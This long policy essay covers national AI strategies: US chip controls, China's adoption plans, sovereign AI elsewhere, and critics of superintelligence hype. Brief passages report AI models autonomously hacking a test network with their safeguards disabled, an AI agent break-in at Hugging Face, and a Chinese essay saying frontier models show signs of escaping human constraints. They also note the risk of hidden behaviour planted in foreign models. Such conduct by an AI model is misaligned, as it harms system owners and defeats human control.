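The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* uses its most enthusiastic language for economic growth, promising an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once". But growth is the weakest reason to insist on being first. A country can get much of the benefit of a technology by buying it, as most countries did with electricity, although the profits from selling it go elsewhere. The plan's own online summary says it is "the uses of technology" that create growth.

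Influence over allies depends much more on being their supplier. A government that runs its hospitals and ministries on American models would find it expensive to switch, and so harder to defy Washington on other matters. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) reports that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity. The European Union's planned "gigafactories" and France's larger projects together might supply 2% of the world's computing power.

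*Noteworthy* (2025) is a line-by-line commentary on the plan by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In it, Vivek Chilukuri recalled that the Chinese company Huawei often won contracts for mobile networks by offering financing, equipment and support in one package, and he welcomed the plan's proposal to sell American AI in a similar way. But he saw a tension between demanding "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already worry that Washington will use their dependence against them. If officials openly describe that dependence as a goal, they give allies more reason to pay for their own models and chips.

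### Evidence from networks, codes and war

Recent hacking results are the strongest evidence that a better model can matter to a state. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

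The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But until April no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network. An intelligence agency that had the newest model a few months before its rivals might get into networks they could not and find the weaknesses in its own networks first.

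On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography* that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. According to the Financial Times, the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

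The companies told the US government first, which is a benefit of having the leading labs at home. A state that knew about a serious weakness before anyone else could protect its own messages while reading other people's, perhaps including encrypted traffic it had recorded years earlier. On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. But since two companies made these discoveries independently, a foreign lab with equally good models could probably make them too.

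The evidence from war is harder to interpret. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

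Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, and The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. He said a human makes the final decision. A commander would value Maven's speed, but it leaves people less time to check whether the information about each target is still correct. A more capable model would have helped at Minab only if someone had used it to check that information.

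### Decisive strategic advantage

Some people expect a lead in AI to bring not only better hacking and faster targeting but also a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Trump's phrase "decisive and enduring" sounds similar, but the June memo is mostly about the more modest aim of giving American agencies better tools than their adversaries have.

Superhuman AI might give the country that leads in it a military advantage in several ways. It could do the work of thousands of expert hackers and disable a rival's communications, power supply and data centres at the same time. Automated research could compress decades of weapons development into a few years, giving that country missile defences or drones that nobody else could match. AI could also combine satellite images, sonar and other data to locate the submarines and mobile launchers that a rival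 needs to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle, because the leader would have to stop almost all of them. Suppose a rival has 200 missiles and the leader has a 99% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others:

chance of disabling every missile = 0.99^200 ≈ 13%

On average, two missiles would survive. Even with a 99.9% chance of disabling each one, there would be an 18% chance that at least one got through. In practice, the outcomes might not be independent, since one flaw in the rival's command system could disable every missile, or one wrong assumption could spare dozens. The leader couldn't rehearse the attack on the real missiles, and few presidents would risk several cities on an untested estimate.

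Manufacturing would also take time. An AI might design a much better interceptor in a day, but people or robots would still have to test it, build factories and produce thousands of interceptors. Meanwhile, the rival could steal the design or build more missiles. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

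AI could differ from the bomb if it improved itself so quickly that the leader's advantage kept growing. But speed alone doesn't stop a follower from reaching the leader's present level a few months later, as the earlier arithmetic showed. A decisive advantage would probably require either a much longer lead than any lab has now or an attack that needed no new hardware, such as a cyberattack that reached the rival's nuclear forces. Neither seems likely soon. But an official who gave China even a 2% chance of getting such an advantage would have a strong reason to want the United States to stay ahead.

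### Keeping chips from China

The United States government can control advanced chips more easily than ideas because chips are physical goods that only a few companies can make. American companies design most of the best ones, and allied countries supply much of the equipment for making them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Action Plan justifies "denying our foreign adversaries access" to computing power as a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security. It proposes using features on the chips to verify their location, and extending controls to the components of chipmaking machines.

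For years a Chinese lab could avoid the restrictions by renting chips in another country's data centre. The USCC warned of this "leakage" in 2024. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each of its models came out three months behind the best American one, Moonshot would be nine months behind just before its next release on a six-month schedule, and 15 months behind on a 12-month schedule. A company hoping for looser rules might exaggerate the damage, and a licence requirement isn't a complete ban. Still, the forecast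 suggests that computing power limits one of China's best labs.

The controls have drawbacks, and they work against other parts of the strategy. Ruby Scanlon of CNAS warned that broad restrictions could deprive American and allied firms of the revenue that funds their research, particularly if foreign competitors kept selling similar equipment. China already had a $43 billion drive to develop its own version of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and losing access to foreign ones gives it more reason to pursue that effort. Scanlon's colleague Geoff Gertz pointed out that the administration's reversal of its policy on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China had left allies unsure what the strategy was. The Washington Sun reported that, as of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

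### Why better models may not mean more power

Officials concede that inventing AI is different from using it. In the Action Plan, they describe the bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations. The US military is among the largest and most established of these. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) presents the June memo as an attempt to speed up adoption.

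How quickly each military adopts new models could matter more than the gap between US and Chinese labs. Suppose US forces take 12 months to put a new model into service and Chinese forces take six. If Chinese labs are three months behind, Chinese forces will be using models nine months behind the frontier, while US forces will be 12 months behind. These adoption times are hypothetical, and China's military may well be slower. But the 120 days for rewriting purchasing procedures alone is longer than the three months by which the best Chinese open model trails the leading models.

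The US government also lacks a good way to compare American and foreign AI. Chilukuri noted that intelligence agencies study foreign technology while the Commerce Department studies American technology, and that the government rarely combines the two. Officials could therefore believe they lead in military AI when they lead only in benchmark scores. Janet Egan, also at CNAS, argued that American companies' focus on AGI had led them to invest too little in practical applications. She thought partner countries wanted these applications most and that China might supply them instead.

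Soldiers also need to trust a system before they will rely on it. CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI* highlights a proposed programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to make AI easier to understand and control, because unpredictable systems are hard to use when the stakes are high. In CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz calls the June memo "all about trust". Another contributor rejects the idea that the only options are rapid deployment with few guardrails and no deployment at all. On this view, some safety research adds to military power, and a country that skipped it to build a stronger model sooner might have a weapon its own officers wouldn't use.

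### Trump on risk and regulation

Trump changed his tone on the dangers of AI during the autumn of 2026 but kept opposing strict rules. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he set up a task force whose duties include reporting on the risks. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

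These remarks are easier to reconcile if Trump sees regulation mainly as a handicap in the race. He can then accept that AI is dangerous and still prefer voluntary promises, which he can relax if China gets close. The Super Intelligence Force reflects both concerns, since it is also meant to guard against excessive rules, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Congress may test his position in 2027. Democrats won both houses in November, and Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

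## What China and other governments want from AI

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about getting factories, hospitals and local governments to use AI, although American officials point to China to justify their own hurry. Other governments want faster growth, AI that no foreign country can cut off, or a source of income after oil. Few of them are trying to build superhuman AI themselves, though several help pay for it.

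### China's plans since 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan's best-known goal was to make China the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). According to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, the Council also wanted China to match its competitors by 2020 and lead the world in some fields by 2025. By 2030 it wanted an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth 10 trillion. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily before the government set any targets, so the state was joining a boom they had started.

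China's main AI programme today is AI Plus, which began in August 2025. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets targets for how widely people use AI, but not for how capable it becomes. The Council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It counts AI-equipped phones, computers and cars as smart devices, so China could make much of the progress towards these targets as people replace their old phones.

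The Council applies AI to six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. Its examples include breeding crops, caring for the elderly and supervising public tenders. It also supports new model designs, Chinese AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, all of which would help a country that wanted superintelligence. But the Council lists them as support for the six fields and does not name AGI as a goal.

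Ministries have since turned the programme into plans for specific industries. The energy plan, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions*, covers predicting equipment failures, matching renewable power to demand and replacing people in dangerous coal-mining jobs. The manufacturing plan includes choosing 1,000 companies as models for others to copy, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

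China's legislature passed the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 in March 2026. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the government promises "extraordinary measures" in the plan to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. Planners expect AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan ($1.47 trillion), according to China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan*. The 2017 AI plan had the same figure for related industries in 2030, so the commercial ambition has hardly changed in nine years, unless officials now define the industries differently.

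Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan China's first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a multipurpose chatbot. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German think tank MERICS before the plan passed, Arcesati expected large bets on robots and other physical systems, and summed up the approach as self-reliance, diffusion and a lot of hype. Self-reliance matters more now because this is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted chip sales to China, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes.

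The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, carries out much of this policy. In November 2026 one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, said practical applications should drive technical innovation. 第一财经's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系* (2026) quotes him prioritizing applications in dangerous, dirty or exhausting jobs, such as mining, working at height and disaster relief. But the agency also values frontier research. In July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, praised the trillion-parameter open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot and promised more basic research on training methods and agents, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*.

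### What the Chinese government fears

China still had no single national AI law in early November 2026, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). At the NDRC's briefing on 3 November, Wang promised to speed up work on one. Under the rest of his programme, as described in 周's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026), the government would set safety standards for AI systems from development through use and press companies to report incidents promptly. It would also create "sandboxes" where companies could test products under supervision, watch for job losses and discourage emotional dependence on chatbots. Wang added that no country could make AI safe by itself and called for shared warnings about flaws and risks, according to 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026).

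Two weeks later, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger warning. 青原 (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that in an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

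The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. 青原 writes much more about the gap between rich and poor countries and complaints about export controls and exclusive clubs of states. 青原 also wants the United Nations and a new AI organisation in Shanghai to have a larger role. The essay therefore also serves China's campaign for more say over international rules. It calls for AI to stay under human control but does not propose a pause.

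Others in China have gone further. In February 2026 Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, discussed the dangers of superintelligence with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. He concluded that it was "better to slow down a bit" and build a foundation for safety. China Daily published the interview in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng does not speak for the government, but state newspapers would probably not promote his view if the leadership had told the country to race.

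### What Alibaba and DeepSeek want

Some Chinese companies name AGI or superintelligence as their goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, did so in the September 2025 speech described earlier. He also promised to add to the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion, or $18 billion a year) that Alibaba had already pledged to spend on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. Alibaba rents out computing and sells access to its models, so it would gain from persuading customers that they will need far more of both, but its spending is too large for the goal to be only a slogan.

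*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used Wu's roadmap to argue against a moratorium on superintelligence. The institute warned that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The roadmap is good evidence that a large Chinese company would continue, but much weaker evidence about the Chinese state, just as Mark Zuckerberg's plans for superintelligence are poor evidence of what the White House wants.

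DeepSeek seems less commercial. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2023 that the company would work on AGI and not rush into applications. In a second interview a year later, he said it had enough money but was held back by the ban on advanced chips. He also wanted Chinese companies to contribute original research after decades of commercialising other people's inventions. Liang could afford to wait for profits because his hedge fund paid for the research.

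DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and attended a meeting of business leaders with President Xi Jinping the following month. The meetings show official approval, but not that Xi shares Liang's goal, since a government that only wanted cheap, capable models for its factories would have been just as pleased with DeepSeek.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

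A government could hide its intentions more easily than it could hide a large project. Four kinds of evidence would help distinguish a race to superintelligence from an attempt to spread AI through the economy.

| Evidence | What a race would probably look like | What is visible in China |
|---|---|---|
| Control of computing power | The state gathers the best chips for one or two projects | Many companies and local governments hold chips, and planners want to connect them in a national network |
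| Secrecy | Leading researchers stop publishing and labs keep their models private | The best labs release their models for anyone to download |
| Funding | Most of the money goes to training frontier models | Money also goes to chips, networks and industrial trials, with no published breakdown |
| Official language | Leaders name superintelligence as a goal and set a date | Leaders set dates for adoption, mention AGI in one plan and warn about losing control |

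Secrecy is the most revealing sign that a government expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance, since such a government would hardly want its best labs to give their models to rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that the United States was working on an atomic bomb. Chinese labs still publish their methods, and officials boast about how often the labs' models are downloaded. However, there are some signs of tighter control. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

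China's chip shortage also suggests that its government is not racing to build superintelligence. The country has so few advanced chips that a secret project using hundreds of thousands would leave companies such as Alibaba noticeably short. Moonshot, one of China's best labs, has depended on renting chips abroad. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably have found Moonshot a supply at home.

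China's expected investment also looks modest for a race. 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that in July Jiang cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan (about $590 billion) in new direct investment in the national computing network between 2026 and 2030. That is less than the roughly $800 billion of compute that Anthropic alone has committed to. A forecast of investment isn't quite comparable with a company's contracts, and the network will serve ordinary computing as well as AI. Still, by the end of June China had 2.8 times as much AI computing power as a year earlier, although Jiang warned against everyone rushing to build at once.

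In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think China's public statements and behaviour don't suggest it is trying to build superintelligence first. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying that promotes this story, and they gain if officials believe it.

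The historian Niall Ferguson takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), which describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, that only money and physical limits restrain. Helen Toner's view lies between these positions, since she thinks parts of the Chinese government have wanted AGI for years. Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a race, because two countries can race to build better chips, models and weapons without either aiming at superintelligence.

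China's AI adoption targets are better evidence that it isn't racing to build superintelligence than its warnings about losing control. Officials across the country have to spend time and money meeting the targets, whereas Chinese leaders could fear superintelligence and build it anyway, as several American founders are doing. On balance, the state is mainly trying to spread AI through the economy and make its own chips, while some Chinese companies pursue AGI with its approval.

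China's approach to AI could change quickly. A cluster built to serve factories can also train a frontier model, and Beijing could order labs to stop publishing within a day. Rendall and colleagues warn that China might start racing if it came to believe the United States already was. American officials can't be sure what China's leaders intend, so they have some reason to prepare for a race, even though preparing makes one more likely.

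### Growth and public services in Britain and India

Britain's government hopes AI will raise productivity, which has grown very slowly since the 2008 financial crisis. In January 2025 it accepted a plan by the technology investor Matt Clifford to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, create zones where data centres could get planning permission and electricity faster, and use AI throughout public services. It set aside £2 billion for the plan that June. In September, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft.

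The British government also buys AI for its own use. When it gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant for three months, they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which would amount to about two and a half working weeks a year. But those were their own estimates, and a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no firm evidence that time saved had made staff more productive. Neither trial needed anything close to superhuman AI, and Britain could gain from a better assistant whichever country built it.

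India has a similar aim but far less money per person. In March 2024 its cabinet approved 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.25 billion, for a five-year AI programme. The largest part pays for computing power, which the government rents to startups, universities and researchers at a subsidised price of around a dollar an hour per chip. The government has also supported models for India's many languages, since a farmer who speaks only Odia gets little from a service that works best in English. In 2025 it chose the startup Sarvam to build a national model and gave the company access to 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips.

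Foreign companies are spending much more in India than the state is. In December 2025 Microsoft alone promised $17.5 billion over four years, fourteen times the budget of the national programme. India gets construction, jobs and local computing capacity, but Microsoft owns the data centres and keeps the profit from renting them out. The national programme is useful mainly for things companies would neglect, such as cheap computing for universities.

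### Independence in Europe and South Korea

In May 2025 European officials saw a risk of depending on American technology. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Losing access to American AI could disrupt much more than email at a ministry that used it for most of its work.

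France has tried to build a national alternative around Mistral, a Paris company that trains its own models. The state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in it, and the armed forces agreed in January 2026 to use its models on French-controlled systems. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France. Most of it was private money for data centres, and €30 billion to €50 billion was due to come from the United Arab Emirates. The European Commission announced at the same summit that it hoped to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.

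These headline figures are easy to misread because they combine public money, private plans and loans that nobody has yet made. Foreign ownership also limits how much independence the money can buy. A French data centre with Emirati owners and American chips is subject to French law and close to French users, but the Emirati and American governments still have some influence over it.

South Korea's 2026 budget included 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI, roughly three times as much as the year before. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and to companies including Samsung, SK and Hyundai. The government also organised a contest for five teams to build Korean models. It planned to drop the weaker teams in stages and give the remaining teams chips and data. It wanted the winning models to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading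 foreign models.

The Korean government soon had to decide what counts as a national model. In January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver from the contest because the part of Naver's model that processed images used components Alibaba had already trained. Developers everywhere build on open models, and adapting someone else's model is often the fastest way to get a good one, but the judges cared more about whether Korea could make the whole thing itself.

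### Income after oil in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy, spare land and large state funds. They expect demand for oil to fall eventually, but oil still supplied about 60% of the Saudi government's revenue in 2024. Both countries invest in foreign labs, host the labs' data centres and buy their products, so they have more ways to profit from AI than most governments do.

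A state that invests in an AI lab gets a share of the lab's profits without having to train a good model itself. Abu Dhabi's technology fund, MGX, has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so it could do well whichever of them led. In early 2026 Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, said it had invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired it. A small shareholder has little say over what a lab builds, but its money helps pay for the pursuit of superhuman AI, even if it wants only a good return.

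A host earns much less if it supplies only land and electricity than if it also owns the chips. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which at 5 cents each costs $438 million. Oracle's reported contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts, or about $13 billion a year per gigawatt. The owner of the chips therefore receives about thirty times as much as the seller of the power, but also pays tens of billions of dollars for equipment that wears out within several years. Saudi Arabia's oil exports bring in roughly $200 billion a year, so selling electricity to data centres could replace only a small fraction of that income.

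This is one reason Gulf companies want to own the facilities. The Emirati company G42 is building a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners, as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Humain has said it wants almost two gigawatts of its own by 2030. The countries can also use some of the capacity for government services, oil companies and Arabic-language models.

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also expect to gain influence. If companies in Africa and South Asia relied on computing in the Gulf, their governments and Washington would have more reason to stay on good terms with the Gulf states. But the United States also has influence over both countries. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 had to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's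 Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, on condition that they met American security requirements. The war with Iran also gives foreign customers a reason to hesitate before relying on data centres in the Gulf.

### What a country gains from sovereign AI

Sovereign AI means models and compute that a country controls without depending on foreign companies or governments. Almost no country has it by that definition, because most of the best chips are American designs made in Taiwan and every leading model comes from the United States or China. A government would learn more by asking how long its services would keep working if a foreign supplier stopped cooperating.

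| What the country has | What happens if the foreign supplier stops |
|---|---|
| Access to a foreign model over the internet | The service can stop the same day |
| A foreign company's data centre on its own soil | The service can still stop, because the company controls it |
| A downloaded open-weight model on chips it owns | The model keeps working but gets no updates from its developer |
| A model it trained itself, on chips it owns | The model keeps working, and local staff can improve it until the chips become obsolete |

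Owning the chips and having a copy of the model does the most to protect a government from losing access to AI. The government doesn't have to train the model itself, since the best open-weight models are free and only a few months behind the leaders. This is the main weakness of the case for spending billions on a national model. Sweden, for example, could run Kimi in a Swedish data centre, and Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed it, would have no way to turn it off.

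Still, a country gains some advantages by training its own models. Local developers know what data they used, can give more weight to their own language and history, and need not worry that a foreign lab has hidden unwanted behaviour in the model. A country that uses Chinese models instead will often get answers that follow Chinese censorship rules on subjects such as Taiwan. Training models also keeps people in the country who understand them, so it can make better-informed choices when it buys from abroad. A country can get many of these benefits for far less money by retraining an open model, although hidden unwanted behaviour might survive the retraining.

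Most countries can't afford to develop frontier AI models. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026, more than South Korea's AI budget for the whole year and nearly eight times India's five-year AI budget. If the most capable models became essential for defending networks or designing weapons, a national model a year or two behind would be a poor substitute. European governments could pool their money, but they would then have to agree on where to build and whose companies to support.

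A country may get more protection from making something that the leading powers need than from copying what they already have. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-speed memory in advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the American government cut South Korea off from AI, it would risk its own supply of memory. India and the Gulf states have no comparable control over the supply chain, so they must rely more on money, large markets and good relations with Washington.

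## The view that superintelligence is mainly a story for investors and regulators

Some critics think AI companies talk about superintelligence mainly because it benefits them, whether or not the technology ever arrives. They argue that such talk attracts investors and staff, wins favourable rules from governments that fear China, and draws attention away from the harm existing AI does. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are often grouped with these critics, expect AI to change the economy greatly but slowly, and they don't accuse the companies of bad faith.

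### Raising money with a distant goal

In 2019 a journalist asked Sam Altman how OpenAI would make money. Altman said he had no idea, but that once the company had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn investors a return. The audience laughed, but Altman insisted that "it is what I actually believe is gonna happen". The technology writer Brian Merchant opens with this exchange in a December 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies.

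Merchant argues that AGI took the place of a business plan at OpenAI. The founders spoke of "human-level AI" at the company's launch in 2015. They made AGI central to their 2018 charter, soon after Musk left and while they were working out how to raise billions of dollars. The term appeared in the headline announcing Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. In May 2024, after the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice, the company announced a new safety council and a new model on the path to AGI.

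The link between OpenAI's mentions of AGI and its fundraising is looser than Merchant suggests. By his own account, OpenAI didn't explicitly mention AGI when it announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, by far its biggest deal until then. OpenAI is also nearly always raising money, so its mentions of AGI would often fall near a funding round by chance.

A distant goal can still support a high price, because investors multiply a small chance by a huge prize:

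value today = chance of success × value if it succeeds ÷ (1 + required yearly return)^years

In late 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, when it had about $3.4 billion in annualised revenue. At ten times revenue, which an investor might pay for an ordinary fast-growing software company, it would have been worth $34 billion. An investor who wanted a return of 15% a year could justify the other $123 billion or so by assuming a 5% chance that OpenAI would be worth $10 trillion in ten years. Raising that chance to 6% would add about $25 billion, or seven years of OpenAI's revenue at the time. Nobody could have shown in 2024 whether 5% or 6% was correct, so a persuasive account of AGI was worth a lot of money. Private companies benefit most, because the keenest investors set the price and doubters have no easy way to bet against the shares.

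AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes AGI as central to AI companies' pitch for investment. It cites a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, was already worth $30 billion. The company had no product on sale, so almost all of its valuation depended on what it might build. The pitch also works with stock market investors. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, writes that much of SpaceX's case to investors depended on the claim that AGI or superintelligence was close.

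Some backers can do well even if AGI never comes. Merchant reports that Microsoft provided much of its investment in OpenAI as credits for its cloud service, Azure. In return, Microsoft got a claim on OpenAI's profits, a cut of its sales and a large customer for its data centres. In October 2025 Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of OpenAI, which had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A supplier that funds its customer this way can report growing sales, and those sales then make the customer look like a better investment. Banks have less at stake in the outcome. According to In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket*, they collected $550 million in fees on Anthropic's share offering, and they keep those fees however the shares perform.

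Merchant argues that warning that a product could kill everyone can attract investors because managers who hope to save on wages find an all-powerful product more alluring, and customers will trust the company that has presented itself as careful. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) similarly describes technology leaders who call superintelligence inevitable and themselves its only safe guardians. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) claims that fear of extinction has sped up the industry as much as anything else. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) says the warnings have left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit".

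Some customers and investors may react that way. But the warnings also give governments a reason to restrict the companies, and people with nothing to sell, including Geoffrey Hinton after he left Google, have issued the same warnings.

### Lobbying that cites the race with China

Soon after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told him in a newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War." Scale sold data to AI labs and worked for the Pentagon, so it stood to gain if both spent more. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed safety regulation on the grounds that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance. His firm owned part of OpenAI and many other AI startups.

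Companies can present an ordinary commercial request as a matter of national security by citing the race with China. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI asked the White House to protect its right to train models on copyrighted material. It warned that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies couldn't, the race was "effectively over". It also asked for relief from state AI laws. Publishers and state legislators who opposed these requests had to answer the charge that they were helping China, in addition to the usual arguments about fairness and cost.

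AI Now's staff still make this kind of objection. In November 2026, Kate Brennan responded to an essay by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer by saying that a private company was advocating policies for its own benefit, according to AI Now Institute's *Press* page. By then the president was making the race argument himself. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes Trump telling the United Nations in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins".

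But lobbying explains Washington's reluctance to regulate AI better than it explains Washington's fear of China. American officials worried about China without Silicon Valley's prompting. They restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the restrictions cost Nvidia, one of the industry's most powerful companies, a great deal of business.

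If superintelligence is a story for regulators, the industry also tells more than one version of it and disagrees about what regulators should do. Andreessen cites China to argue against safety rules, while Anthropic cites catastrophic risk to argue for some. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a California law that requires frontier labs to publish their safety plans. The same year, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured lighter rules.

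### Distraction from present harms

In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue more broadly that "AI" is a marketing term for many unrelated kinds of automation, and that language models produce plausible text without understanding it. They think the people who promise abundance and the people who warn of extinction both greatly exaggerate what the technology can do. Meanwhile, they argue, companies take writers' and artists' work without paying, employers use chatbots as an excuse to make jobs worse, and public agencies let unreliable software make decisions about people's lives.

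Sinha made a similar complaint in September 2026, writing that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" that month's discussion of AI policy, as they seemed to do at least once a year. The immediate causes were the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic. In November, AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, told Wired that existing methods of risk assessment, which have rigorous standards, were a better guide than unsubstantiated claims about extinction.

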